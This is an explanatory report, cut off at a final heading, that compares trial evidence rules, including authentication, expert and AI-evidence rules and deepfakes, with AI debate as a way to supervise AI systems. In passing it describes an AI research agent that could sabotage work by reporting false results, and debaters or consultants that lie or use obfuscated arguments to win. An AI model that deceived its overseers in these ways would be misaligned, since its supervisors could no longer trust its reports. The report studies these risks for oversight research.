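# Exhibits, disclosure duties and checkable evidence in trials and in AI debate

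## What is AI debate, and what would count as evidence in it?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check on their own. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge who knows less or is less capable than they are, and the judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

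AI debate is meant to address a problem with how developers train AI models. In a common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and the model is adjusted to produce more of what they rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. A person who cannot make a simulated robot do a backflip can still recognize one, but an answer to a hard question may contain a flaw too subtle for any rater to notice. One remedy is to train a second system to point out flaws. Its criticisms may also be flawed, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and as the replies continue, the exchange becomes a debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent example, in which an AI agent doing research inside an AI company could sabotage that research by reporting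 false results, and learns through debate training to report honestly.

### The debate game

In its simplest form the game runs as follows.

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent won.
5. The game is zero-sum: each agent tries to maximize its own chance of winning, and whatever one gains the other loses.

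The judge's instructions can be as loose as "pick the agent who said the most useful true thing". The debate is for training, so once training is over, developers can stop after step 2 and take the answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They carry on until one of them no longer expects to change the judge's mind, and resigns. Neither agent ever lists everything relevant to vacations; together they follow a single line of argument to its end. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient reply to the answer she gave. The thought is that strong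 opponents will steer towards the weakest point in each other's case, so the one path they take tells the judge something about all the paths they avoided. (For idealized players the authors back this up with a proof from complexity theory.)

The proposal in "AI safety via debate" depends on its central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is so, a lie loses to a competent opponent, and training agents to win should make them honest. The zero-sum reward matters because nobody has an independent test of honesty. Without one, a scheme meant to reward both agents when both are honest could let them collude on a consistent pair of lies.

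The authors say that whether the claim holds in any given setting is an empirical question. They worry, for instance, that a judge who already believes a falsehood will keep believing it. Later experiments with human debaters found another problem, the obfuscated argument, which is a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can locate. Buhl and colleagues explain that a dishonest debater can use such an argument to force a draw in the classic form of the game, where a debater loses for failing to find the flaw in the opponent's case.

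### Information asymmetry and consultancy

Debate is hard to test as a way to supervise superhuman systems when no such systems are available. The founding paper's workaround was to use debaters who know more than the judge, in place of debaters who reason better. The debaters can see a source that the judge cannot, and they can pass on only a limited amount of it. Researchers call this set-up information asymmetry.

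Irving and colleagues first tried debate with pictures of handwritten digits. Two debating programs saw the picture, which was hidden from the judge, an image classifier. Each debater named a digit, one honestly and one falsely, and they then took turns revealing six pixels, one at a time. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels and the dishonest one had to commit to a false digit at the start.

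Most later work uses text. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about science fiction stories that averaged 27,700 characters. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the short excerpts they chose to quote from the story. The researchers chose fiction because a judge cannot answer questions about invented events from general knowledge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of story with language models as debaters.

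Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison to show what the opponent contributes to a debate. A single consultant argues for one of two answers, the correct one half the time, and the judge can question the consultant but hears from nobody else. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater faces one expert who cannot be trusted. The consultant gets twice as much space per round as a debater, so the judge sees roughly the same amount of text in both setups.

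The difficulty of this test depends on how well the consultant lies. Human consultants assigned the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges did better when it was dishonest (87% correct) than when it was honest (74%), perhaps because its lies were clumsy and easy to spot. Debate may therefore beat consultancy as much because the consultant lies well as because the opposing debater is useful, so researchers have adjusted the baseline. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) drops the judge's questions and adds "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a consultant's case for each answer side by side. Debate adds only refutation to this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, as the cleaner comparison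 because the consultant isn't put at a disadvantage by having to argue for a falsehood.

Information asymmetry is an imperfect stand-in for the gap between a superhuman system and its judge, because such a system may well reason better than the judge as well as know more. A judge who only lacks a document is in a much better position than one who could not understand it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), information asymmetry is attractive because it creates a clear gap while leaving the judge's reasoning intact. Buhl and colleagues report that the gains seen when debaters have more information had not so far carried over to set-ups where that advantage is smaller or absent. Some researchers now pair strong debaters with weak judges and hide nothing. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two copies of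 Claude Opus 4.5 argue before human non-experts and a range of other models, some of them very small. Removing the hidden source greatly changes the question of evidence, because such a source at least gives the debaters something to quote.

### The trial and the unrevealed coin

The usual comparison is with an adversarial trial. Two advocates each present one party's case to a fact-finder, which may be a jury or a judge sitting alone, and each tries to win. The advocates argue, but the law does not let their arguments stand as proof. The Ninth Circuit's *What is Not Evidence*, a model instruction for juries in the federal courts of the western United States, puts it flatly: "Arguments and statements by lawyers are not evidence." If jurors remember the facts differently from the way a lawyer stated them, their own memory controls. What they may rely on is a short list, which the U.S. District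 Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Jury Instructions* give as sworn testimony, the exhibits received by the court, and any facts the lawyers have agreed on. (An exhibit is a physical object, document or recording put before the fact-finder.)

The inventors of AI debate saw that it resembles a trial but differs in one way. A lawyer has to argue the client's side, whereas an agent in the original game picks its own answer, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. Most experiments since then have assigned the sides, which makes them more like trials. Michael and colleagues also consider the inquisitorial alternative, in which a neutral magistrate investigates and assembles the evidence. They point out that an AI magistrate would already need an incentive to seek the truth, and debate is supposed to provide that incentive.

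If the judge of an AI debate followed the Ninth Circuit's instruction, she would have almost nothing to consider in a purely verbal debate, where she sees only the debaters' statements and has no source, tool or record to check them against. She could consider only the points on which both debaters agreed and whatever she knew or could work out herself.

Sometimes that is enough, as when the dispute narrows to one step of arithmetic and the judge can do the sum. But the vacation debate ends on a claim about how long a passport takes, which the judge can settle if she knows the answer. If she does not, and Alice replies that the expedited service takes eight weeks, the judge has no way to choose between the two agents' assertions.

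Some questions concern material too large to show a person, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky. For these, Irving and colleagues propose letting the agents reveal small parts of the material as they argue. They add that debate works only if the revealed context "cannot be a lie", and give the example of a coin flip where nobody ever shows the coin. Alice says heads, Bob says tails, and Bob can invent any supporting detail that Alice can, so the judge can do no better than stay at even odds. The central claim of debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, fails in this case even if the agents are made cleverer.

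Even limited access to the facts can help a judge a great deal. "AI safety via debate" describes a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who cannot see it. Each debater may reveal only one pixel during the debate. This limit matters less than one might expect. If Alice claims that a certain spot is green and Bob knows it is not, he can reveal that pixel and win; if he doesn't, he has in effect conceded the point. The paper reports that lying in this game was extremely difficult, though it had been played only informally. Most of what the debaters say goes unchecked, but any of it could be checked by a means that neither of them controls. Checkable evidence is material, such as a revealed pixel, whose authenticity the judge can confirm without trusting either side.

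### Authentic, complete and true

The condition that evidence "cannot be a lie" is harder to meet than it looks, because the word "evidence" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* distinguishes, among other senses, the thing a party produces in court from the fact that the thing establishes. In its example, an expert testifies to a fingerprint match and then turns out, under questioning, to have lied. The testimony is still evidence in the sense that it stays in the court's record, but lawyers would also say that there is now no evidence that the accused was in the room.

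An item of evidence is *authentic* if it is what the party offering it says it is. Authentication means only this in American federal courts, and Rule 901(a) in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011) requires only enough evidence to support such a finding. An item is *complete* if nothing has been left out that would change what a reasonable reader takes from it, and *true* if what it asserts is so. None of these properties guarantees another, so a genuine letter may still be full of lies.

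Completeness is the easiest of the three to overlook, but the digit experiment shows how a judge can be misled without it. Debaters could not misreport a pixel, so everything the judge saw was authentic, yet the liars who succeeded often passed off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only inked pixels. An honest debater could not rule out an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

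Experiments with text rely on verified quotes, which are passages that software has matched word for word to the source and marked as genuine before the judge sees them. In Khan and colleagues' version, the software labels any quotation that doesn't match as unverified, and the judge is instructed to trust only the verified ones. Michael and colleagues call their equivalent "ground-truth evidence". That term is nearly right for a short story, whose plot has no facts beyond the text (although characters do lie to one another), but it would be misleading for most other documents.

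Two debaters might dispute whether a factory's pump was safe to use. Both can read the factory's emails, but the judge cannot. One quotes an engineer: "The pump passed its pressure test this morning." Software finds the sentence in the emails and marks it as verified, which shows only that an email contains those words. The next sentence might be "It failed when we ran it again after lunch," or the engineer might never have run the morning test.

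An opponent who also has the emails can supply the missing sentence, and in a lawsuit discovery provides that access. In consultancy, the judge has no opponent to do this. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the mistakes in their human consultancies to judges who could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Access to the emails may not be enough when an engineer's report in them is false. Either debater can quote other passages, some of which may bear on whether the test took place, but the software checks only that each quotation appears in the emails, not that it is true.

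## What gives a court facts that do not rest on an advocate's word?

A jury that disregards the lawyers' speeches still needs something to decide on, and a court can step in when a lawyer offers jurors a speech instead. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a federal case in New York, defence counsel told the jury that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Counsel had no basis for this, and the court threw out the judgment that the defendant had won. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, cites the case as an example of a court's power over argument that has no foundation in the evidence. (Jesse Furman is a federal judge in Manhattan who chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence.)

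The rules, which the U.S. Government Publishing Office prints as amended to December 1, 2024, set out how a party can lay that foundation. They give jurors sources other than the lawyer, but jurors still have to trust someone, and a hypothetical case shows whom.

### A disputed delivery

A toolmaker sues a furniture factory for the price of six lathes. The factory says the lathes never arrived. The toolmaker's lawyer has a signed delivery receipt, a warehouse log obtained from the factory through discovery, an email from the factory's manager, and the truck driver, who is willing to testify.

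Under Rule 602, a witness may testify only about what they know firsthand, and their own testimony can be enough to show that they know it. The driver can tell the jury that on March 3, 2025 he unloaded six crates at the factory's dock and watched a man sign for them. He can't testify that the crates held lathes if he never looked inside, so the toolmaker needs a witness who packed them. Rule 602 keeps out guesswork, and a separate rule limits hearsay, the use of other people's out-of-court statements to prove that what they said is true. The jury still depends on the driver's eyesight, memory and honesty, which the factory's lawyer will test by questioning him.

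Under Rule 901, the party offering the receipt must authenticate it. The driver can identify it as the paper the man signed in front of him, or a colleague who knows the manager's handwriting can recognize the signature. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the receipt genuine, even if she does not believe the witness herself. If it could, the jury sees the receipt and decides for itself, so a forged receipt can reach the jury.

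How much the toolmaker must show also depends on how one reads the rule. On the usual reading, the party offering an exhibit must support every fact its relevance depends on. Here, that might include the fact that the signer worked for the factory. Johnson (2025) argues that the text requires support only for what the party claims about the exhibit. On that reading, the toolmaker could offer the receipt as "the paper the driver brought back" and leave the signer's identity to the rest of the trial.

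A court can admit the warehouse log without a live witness. Rule 902 lists self-authenticating items, including sealed public records, newspapers and, under Rule 902(13), records generated by an electronic system, if a qualified person certifies the system in writing. If a scanner at the dock logged each crate, the jury has to trust the scanner, the worker who pointed it at the crates, and the person who signed the certificate. Rule 902(13), as Furman notes, "covers authenticity, but does not assure reliability". The better reason to believe the log is that the factory's staff made it routinely, before there was anything to sue over.

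On March 4 the manager wrote to the toolmaker, "All six are here, but one has a cracked guard." *Authenticating Digital Evidence* (Grimm, Capra and Joseph, 2017) explains that the test in Rule 901(a) applies to emails as it does to paper. To authenticate the email, the lawyer can point to the sender's address and to details that few people outside the factory would have known. Rule 1002 requires the original when a party wants to prove the content of a writing, recording or photograph, so the toolmaker's sales director can't simply tell the jury what she remembers reading. An accurate printout counts as an original, and a copy will usually do unless someone raises a genuine question about the original. The driver can still describe the delivery without the receipt, because he is proving an event he saw, not the words on the receipt.

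Rule 1002 is the closest legal counterpart to the verified quote in AI debate. Both protect the judge or jury against misquotation. The jury must still trust that the manager counted the lathes properly, although he had no obvious reason to invent a delivery that his employer would have to pay for.

The factory now calls a handwriting examiner, who believes that somebody forged the signature on the receipt. An expert may give opinions about things she did not witness, so Rule 702 sets other conditions. The party calling her must show the court that, more likely than not:

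- her specialized knowledge will help the jury;
- her testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- her opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The Supreme Court had already made trial judges responsible for this screening in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). It suggested that they ask whether the method has been or could be tested, whether it has gone through peer review, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. This is a higher bar than the one for the receipt, because the judge herself has to be persuaded. But few judges or jurors have training in handwriting analysis, so they trust the examiner to apply a method they can't apply themselves. The jurors also trust the judge to have recognized a bad method.

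Two of the devices settle a fact outright. One is judicial notice under Rule 201, which lets a court accept a fact without proof because it is common knowledge or because anyone can look it up in a source beyond reasonable question. The factory's manager says that nobody could have signed on March 3, 2025 because the dock is closed on Sundays. The court can take judicial notice that the date was a Monday. The jury must then treat that fact as conclusive in a civil case, but may decline to in a criminal case.

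The parties can also stipulate to a fact, which means they agree on it so that nobody has to prove it. Here they might agree that the contract was for six lathes. Jurors can generally rely on a stipulation because the two sides want opposite outcomes, so neither is likely to concede a falsehood that hurts its case. This protection is lost if both sides would gain from the same falsehood.

Apart from the Monday and the contract, no rule guarantees the jury that any of this is true. The toolmaker's case is still much stronger than its lawyer's word that the lathes arrived. If they did not arrive, then the driver, the scanner and the manager were all wrong in the same way, through error or dishonesty, and two of those three sources belong to the factory. A lawyer would need the help of several people, some of them on the other side, to fake this record.

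### Do verdicts follow the evidence?

Rules that bring good evidence into court do little unless fact-finders respond to it. The classic study is *The American Jury* (1966), by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel. They asked trial judges to report the jury's verdict in 3,576 criminal trials, along with the verdict they would have reached alone. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the trials. In 19% the jury was for acquittal and the judge for conviction, and in 3% the reverse. The disagreements tended to come in cases where the evidence was close. Kalven and Zeisel proposed that close evidence frees jurors to follow their sympathies, an idea later researchers call the liberation hypothesis.

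Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, partly repeated Kalven and Zeisel's study with more than 300 trials from Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, D.C., and Maricopa County, Arizona. Judges and juries agreed about as often as they had in the original study, whose trials were held almost fifty years earlier. Judges and jurors also separately rated the strength of the evidence. When the evidence was of middling strength by either group's ratings, judges were more inclined than juries to convict.

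Evidence also seems to matter more than who is on trial. In *Juror Decision Making* (1987), Christy Visher analysed interviews with more than 300 jurors from sexual assault trials. Physical evidence and evidence of force dominated their decisions, and the characteristics of the victim and defendant counted for considerably less. In *Strength of Evidence, Extraevidentiary Influence, and the Liberation Hypothesis* (2009), Dennis Devine and colleagues studied 179 criminal jury trials and also found a strong link between the strength of the evidence and the verdict. Devine's 2001 review of 45 years of jury research had reached a similar view.

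These findings are encouraging, but they don't show that verdicts are correct, because none of the researchers knew who was guilty. A juror who has just voted to convict may well remember the evidence as stronger than it was, and a good advocate can make weak evidence look strong to everyone in the courtroom, including the judge who later rates it.

Bruce Spencer (2007), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, estimated jury accuracy without knowing which verdicts were correct, using the same trials as Eisenberg and colleagues. The simplest version of the idea assumes that judge and jury are each right with probability *p* and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they agree 77% of the time, *p* is about 0.87, which is also Spencer's estimate of the highest plausible jury accuracy in these trials. The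 real figure is probably lower, because judge and jury see the same trial and the same misleading exhibit can fool both. Spencer cautions that the trials are not a representative sample.

### Genuine exhibits, wrong readings

The best-documented failures of this kind involve hair comparison. For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with hairs from suspects under a microscope and told juries their conclusions. The problem was what they said about the hairs, which usually everyone accepted as genuine.

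In 2015 the FBI announced the first results of a review of this testimony, carried out with the Justice Department, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The reviewers had found 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony counted against the defendant, and in 257 of them (96%) the examiner had made erroneous statements. Thirty-three of those defendants had been sentenced to death, and nine of the 33 had already been executed. The reviewers counted three kinds of error:

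- saying or implying that a hair came from one particular person and nobody else;
- giving a probability for the match when no data supported one;
- citing the number of hairs the examiner had compared over a career as if it showed that this match was right.

An error here means that the testimony went beyond the science, and the defendant may still have been guilty. In a separate study, Max Houck and Bruce Budowle (2002) looked at 80 cases in which examiners had linked two hairs under the microscope. DNA testing showed that in nine of them the hairs came from different people, which gives some idea of how often the comparisons themselves were wrong.

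Santae Tribble's case shows how an advocate can build on such testimony. At his murder trial in Washington in 1980, an FBI examiner told the jury that a hair from a stocking mask matched Tribble's in all microscopic characteristics. In his closing speech, the prosecutor suggested that there was perhaps one chance in ten million that the hair was someone else's. DNA tests more than thirty years later showed that none of the hairs from the stocking was Tribble's, and that one had come from a dog. Jurors are supposed to give no weight to a figure that comes only from an advocate, but this one probably sounded like part of the laboratory's result.

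Other forensic disciplines have had the same problem as hair comparison. When the National Registry of Exonerations passed 3,000 cases in 2022, it listed false or misleading forensic evidence as a factor in about a quarter of them. John Morgan (2023) reviewed 732 such cases for the National Institute of Justice and found errors connected with 891 of their 1,391 forensic examinations. Some errors were wrong matches. Others came from how a report or witness stated a result, how samples were handled, or how police and lawyers used sound findings. These figures cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't measure how often forensic evidence misleads juries in general. They do show that an authentic exhibit can still help convict the wrong person.

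### Machine output and fabricated recordings

Suppose the toolmaker also has footage from a camera at the dock, and an AI program that analyses it and reports that six crates came off the truck. If an expert relies on the program in her testimony, Rule 702 applies. It is less clear what happens if the toolmaker instead sends an employee who, in Furman's phrase, merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the program works. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin says, in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it. Bellin thinks the American rules are otherwise mostly adequate for AI.

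The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules responded by proposing a new Rule 707, which would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to machine output that a party offers without an expert. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and accepted public comments from August 2025 to February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. It held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Trial lawyers objected that the draft could cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts admit routinely. Others feared that only rich litigants could afford the necessary experts.

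In May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead for now, but it settled on a preferred redraft, which Furman reproduces. The redraft covers "artificial intelligence" rather than anything "machine-generated", and it requires the party offering the output to notify the other side. That party would usually have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, although in exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The accompanying note suggests that courts ask whether anyone had validated the system in similar conditions, whether others could reproduce or audit its output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the court should usually exclude the answer unless an expert can show that the process has a low error rate.

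The note also acknowledges that, even with this screening, nobody can cross-examine a program the way a lawyer can question a human expert in front of jurors. It therefore suggests that courts consider warning jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

Now suppose the factory replies that the dock footage is a deepfake, a recording that someone fabricated with AI. Rule 707 would not help, because it concerns output that the offering party admits is AI's. The question here is authenticity, and Rule 901 sets its low bar on the assumption that a witness who recognizes a recording is some protection against forgery. An honest witness may now recognize a scene that never took place. The committee has a working draft of a Rule 901(c) with two steps:

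1. The factory would have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated the footage with generative AI. An accusation alone would not do.
2. If it managed that, the toolmaker would have to show the court that the footage was more likely than not authentic, and the word of someone familiar with the scene would not ordinarily be enough.

The first step is meant to prevent the opposite abuse, in which a party dismisses genuine recordings because any recording might be fake. Lawyers call the benefit a dishonest party gets from this doubt the "liar's dividend". Courts already resist it to some degree. The Iowa Supreme Court has held that merely suggesting a video could be a deepfake does not keep it out of evidence, according to the law blog internetcases (2026).

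The committee has kept Rule 901(c) in reserve because few courts have needed it. Of the 931 judges who answered a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, only 15 had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). But that count leaves out any fake good enough to escape notice, and the fakes that courts do catch may be the clumsy ones. EIN Presswire's *National Center for State Courts raises alarm over AI-generated evidence* describes what was probably the first time a court detected a deepfake that a party had submitted as genuine, in California in September 2025. The video was crude, the plaintiffs had no lawyer, and the judge dismissed their case.

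Fakes may become impossible to detect as they improve. At a meeting of the committee in Boston on October 15, 2026, Shira Anderson, a policy adviser at OpenAI, said she did not expect there to be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images in the future. Devin Norder of Meta added that people can no longer tell the output of the most advanced models from authentic media, according to N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo*, a Mexican news report. If they are right, courts will have to rely less on how a recording looks and more on where it came from, who kept it, and whether other evidence agrees with it. In the case of the dock footage, the scanner's log and the manager's email would still support it.

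Neither federal proposal was close to adoption in late 2026. The September report from U.S. Courts (2026) lists both as still under discussion. At the Boston meeting, the panellists had trouble separating "AI-generated" conclusions from the output of ordinary software, which would make it hard to know when Rule 707 applied. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. In November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

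Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has sent the province's attorney general a proposal that would require parties who rely on AI-generated evidence to disclose which system they used, what prompts they gave it and how its developers trained it, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). The proposal was still awaiting approval in mid-November.

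## How much checkable evidence does a judge need, in theory?

The jury in the lathe case could weigh what the lawyers said against a receipt, a scanner's log and an email, but the judge of a purely verbal debate has no such evidence. A short derivation shows what she loses without it when both debaters argue as well as anyone could. The derivation is original to this report but needs only standard facts about zero-sum games.

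### Words alone

Take the unrevealed coin again. It lies under a cup, heads or tails with equal probability, and only the debaters have seen it. Alice must argue for heads and Bob for tails. Suppose that two things are true:

1. Each debater can make the same statements whichever way up the coin is.
2. The judge's reaction to any given exchange is the same whichever way up the coin is.

The debaters then have the same moves and the same chances of winning whether the coin shows heads or tails, so they are playing the same game in both cases. A finite zero-sum game has a value, which here is the probability *v* that Alice wins when both sides play optimally. One game has only one value. Alice therefore wins with probability *v* when she is right and with probability *v* when she is wrong, and the judge is right with probability

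½*v* + ½(1 − *v*) = ½.

When heads and tails are equally likely, the value of *v* doesn't affect the judge's overall accuracy. If she leans towards heads and *v* is 0.9, she is right nine times in ten when the coin shows heads and one time in ten when it shows tails, which averages to half. If heads instead has probability *p*, she is right with probability *pv* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*), which is never more than the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. She could do at least as well by skipping the debate and picking the likelier answer. A shrewder judge would change *v*, but as long as the two assumptions hold, she would still do no better than that.

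In the original game the agents choose their own answers, and the reward gives them no reason to answer truthfully, since any answer that is optimal when true is also optimal when false. Both might still say "heads" when the coin shows heads, because honesty doesn't lower their reward.

There are four ways out of this result:

- *Moves that only the truth permits.* If Alice may lift the cup, she can show the judge a head only when there is a head to show. Exhibits work like this when nobody can forge them.
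- *A judge who can check something unaided.* If the dispute comes down to a sum, the judge will react differently to a right total and a wrong one. Her general knowledge helps in the same way.
- *Lies that cost something.* A penalty for perjury makes a dishonest win worth less than an honest one. Somebody must be able to discover the lie, at least sometimes, or the penalty will fall on honest and dishonest debaters alike.
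- *Play that falls short of optimal.* A liar may be slow to invent details, or may contradict herself.

The last of these is unreliable because it may disappear as training improves the debaters. For instance, human judges who detected GPT-4's clumsy lies as a consultant may have benefited from a weakness that later models don't share.

### Costless talk and provable statements

Economists studied the same problem long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a better-informed sender whose message influences a receiver's decision that affects them both. The message has no direct effect on either party's payoff, and the receiver can't verify it. Economists call this cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which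 interval contains the truth.

To see why, suppose a roofer knows what share of a roof needs replacing, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The owner wants to replace exactly that share, but the roofer wants her to replace 0.1 more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the share they want replaced. If she believed his exact figures, he would inflate them. But he can credibly tell her whether the share is above or below 0.3. She then replaces the average share for that range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When the true share is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so he gains nothing by misreporting. If he wanted her to replace at least 0.25 more than needed, she could learn nothing from what he told her.

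The roofer can convey some information because he and the owner partly want the same thing. A debater rewarded only for winning, whatever the truth, has no such common interest with the judge. The coin derivation shows that adding an opponent rewarded the same way does not create a common interest.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes another approach, which assumes that people can withhold information but not lie about it. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) studies a case between these extremes, in which several informed speakers address a decision maker in turn and can prove only some of what they say. It shows when the decision maker has a rule for interpreting the speakers that always leads her to the whole truth, even if she knows very little about what they want or how they will argue. If she knows only that their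 interests conflict, "surprisingly little provability is needed". An earlier version, *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992), lists trials among the settings where this might apply.

A simple example shows how little proof a judge can need. A parcel is in one of ten lockers, and Alice and Bob both know which. Alice names a locker, and Bob may open one. The judge believes Alice unless Bob opens the locker she named and it is empty, in which case Bob wins. A false claim is certain to lose, so Alice tells the truth, and the judge learns where the parcel is without anybody opening a locker. Bob only needs to be able to prove that the parcel is not where Alice says, and to want to, since he would leave the locker shut if he also gained from her lie.

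Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, asked which rules of debate give a listener the best chance of reaching the right conclusion when she doesn't have time to hear everything. Their example, which Blanchenay (2010) sets out in *Sequential versus simultaneous debates*, has five points, each favouring one of the two debaters. The debater with more points in their favour should win, and each debater can raise only points that really favour their own side.

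That gives 32 possible cases. If only Alice speaks and she may show two points, the best rule for the listener gets 4 of the 32 cases wrong. If Alice shows one point and Bob answers with one, the best rule gets only 3 wrong, although the listener still sees just two points. One such rule accepts only certain answers:

| Alice raises | Bob wins if he answers with |
|---|---|
| Point 1 | Point 2 |
| Point 2 | Point 3 or 5 |
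| Point 3 | Point 4 |
| Point 4 | Point 2 or 5 |
| Point 5 | Point 1 |

The rule is arbitrary if the points are taken only at their literal meaning. If Alice raises point 1 and Bob replies with point 4, each has shown one favourable point, yet Alice wins. The listener infers that Bob would have raised point 2 if he could, so point 2 must favour Alice as well. The rule fails only when Alice's favourable points are exactly 1 and 2, 3 and 4, or 1 and 5. So in a well-designed debate, a listener learns both from what a debater shows and from what he could have shown but didn't.

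### One pixel and one prime

The cat-or-dog game, with its one revealable pixel per debater, works the same way. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit it's an eye, so he says the picture shows a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They go on until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, which Alice reveals.

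A debater who doesn't use her pixel concedes the point, so a single pixel discourages lying about any claim that the debaters can trace back to pixels. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, identify three ways a debater can lose: she can contradict her answer, contradict something she said earlier, or make a false claim specific enough for the judge to check. A liar who avoids checkable claims tends to contradict her answer or her earlier statements. This depends on the judge noticing contradictions and holding each debater to what she has said.

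Irving and colleagues' other example, counting the prime numbers up to some large limit, needs no exhibit. The judge can test whether any one number is prime but could never test them all. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. She then splits that half in two, and so on.

With a limit of 16, there are six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says there are seven. She says four are between 1 and 8, which is correct, and three are between 9 and 16, which is one too many. Bob picks 9 to 16. Alice says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob picks 13 to 16. She says there is one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16, and Bob picks 15 to 16. Alice now has to say which of those two numbers is prime, and she says 15. The judge works out that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice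 loses.

Each round halves the range, so a limit of 2¹⁰⁰, which has 31 digits, takes only 100 rounds. The judge adds and subtracts during the debate and tests a single number at the end. The coin derivation does not apply to her because her reaction to "15 is prime" depends on whether 15 is prime.

### The PSPACE theorem

Irving and colleagues generalize this with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP contains problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe it is far larger than the other two.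 PSPACE includes counting primes and finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps produces the right answer. A judge working alone can answer only questions in P. With one adviser, Alice, who proposes solutions, she can handle NP. Adding Bob lets her settle questions of the form "is there a statement by Alice that survives every reply by Bob?", and each further turn adds another "is there" or "for every". Polynomially long chains of this kind cover exactly the problems in PSPACE.

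The theorem makes strong assumptions about the judge, who is an algorithm that the designers choose to suit the problem. She reads the whole debate, applies her rule without error, and has no prior beliefs that a clever phrase could exploit. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the question contains everything that determines its answer, as a question about primes does but one about a covered coin does not.

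Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy. They take it to suggest that once a judge is competent enough, only the debaters' abilities limit debate, and they leave open whether people are that competent.

### Checking one step

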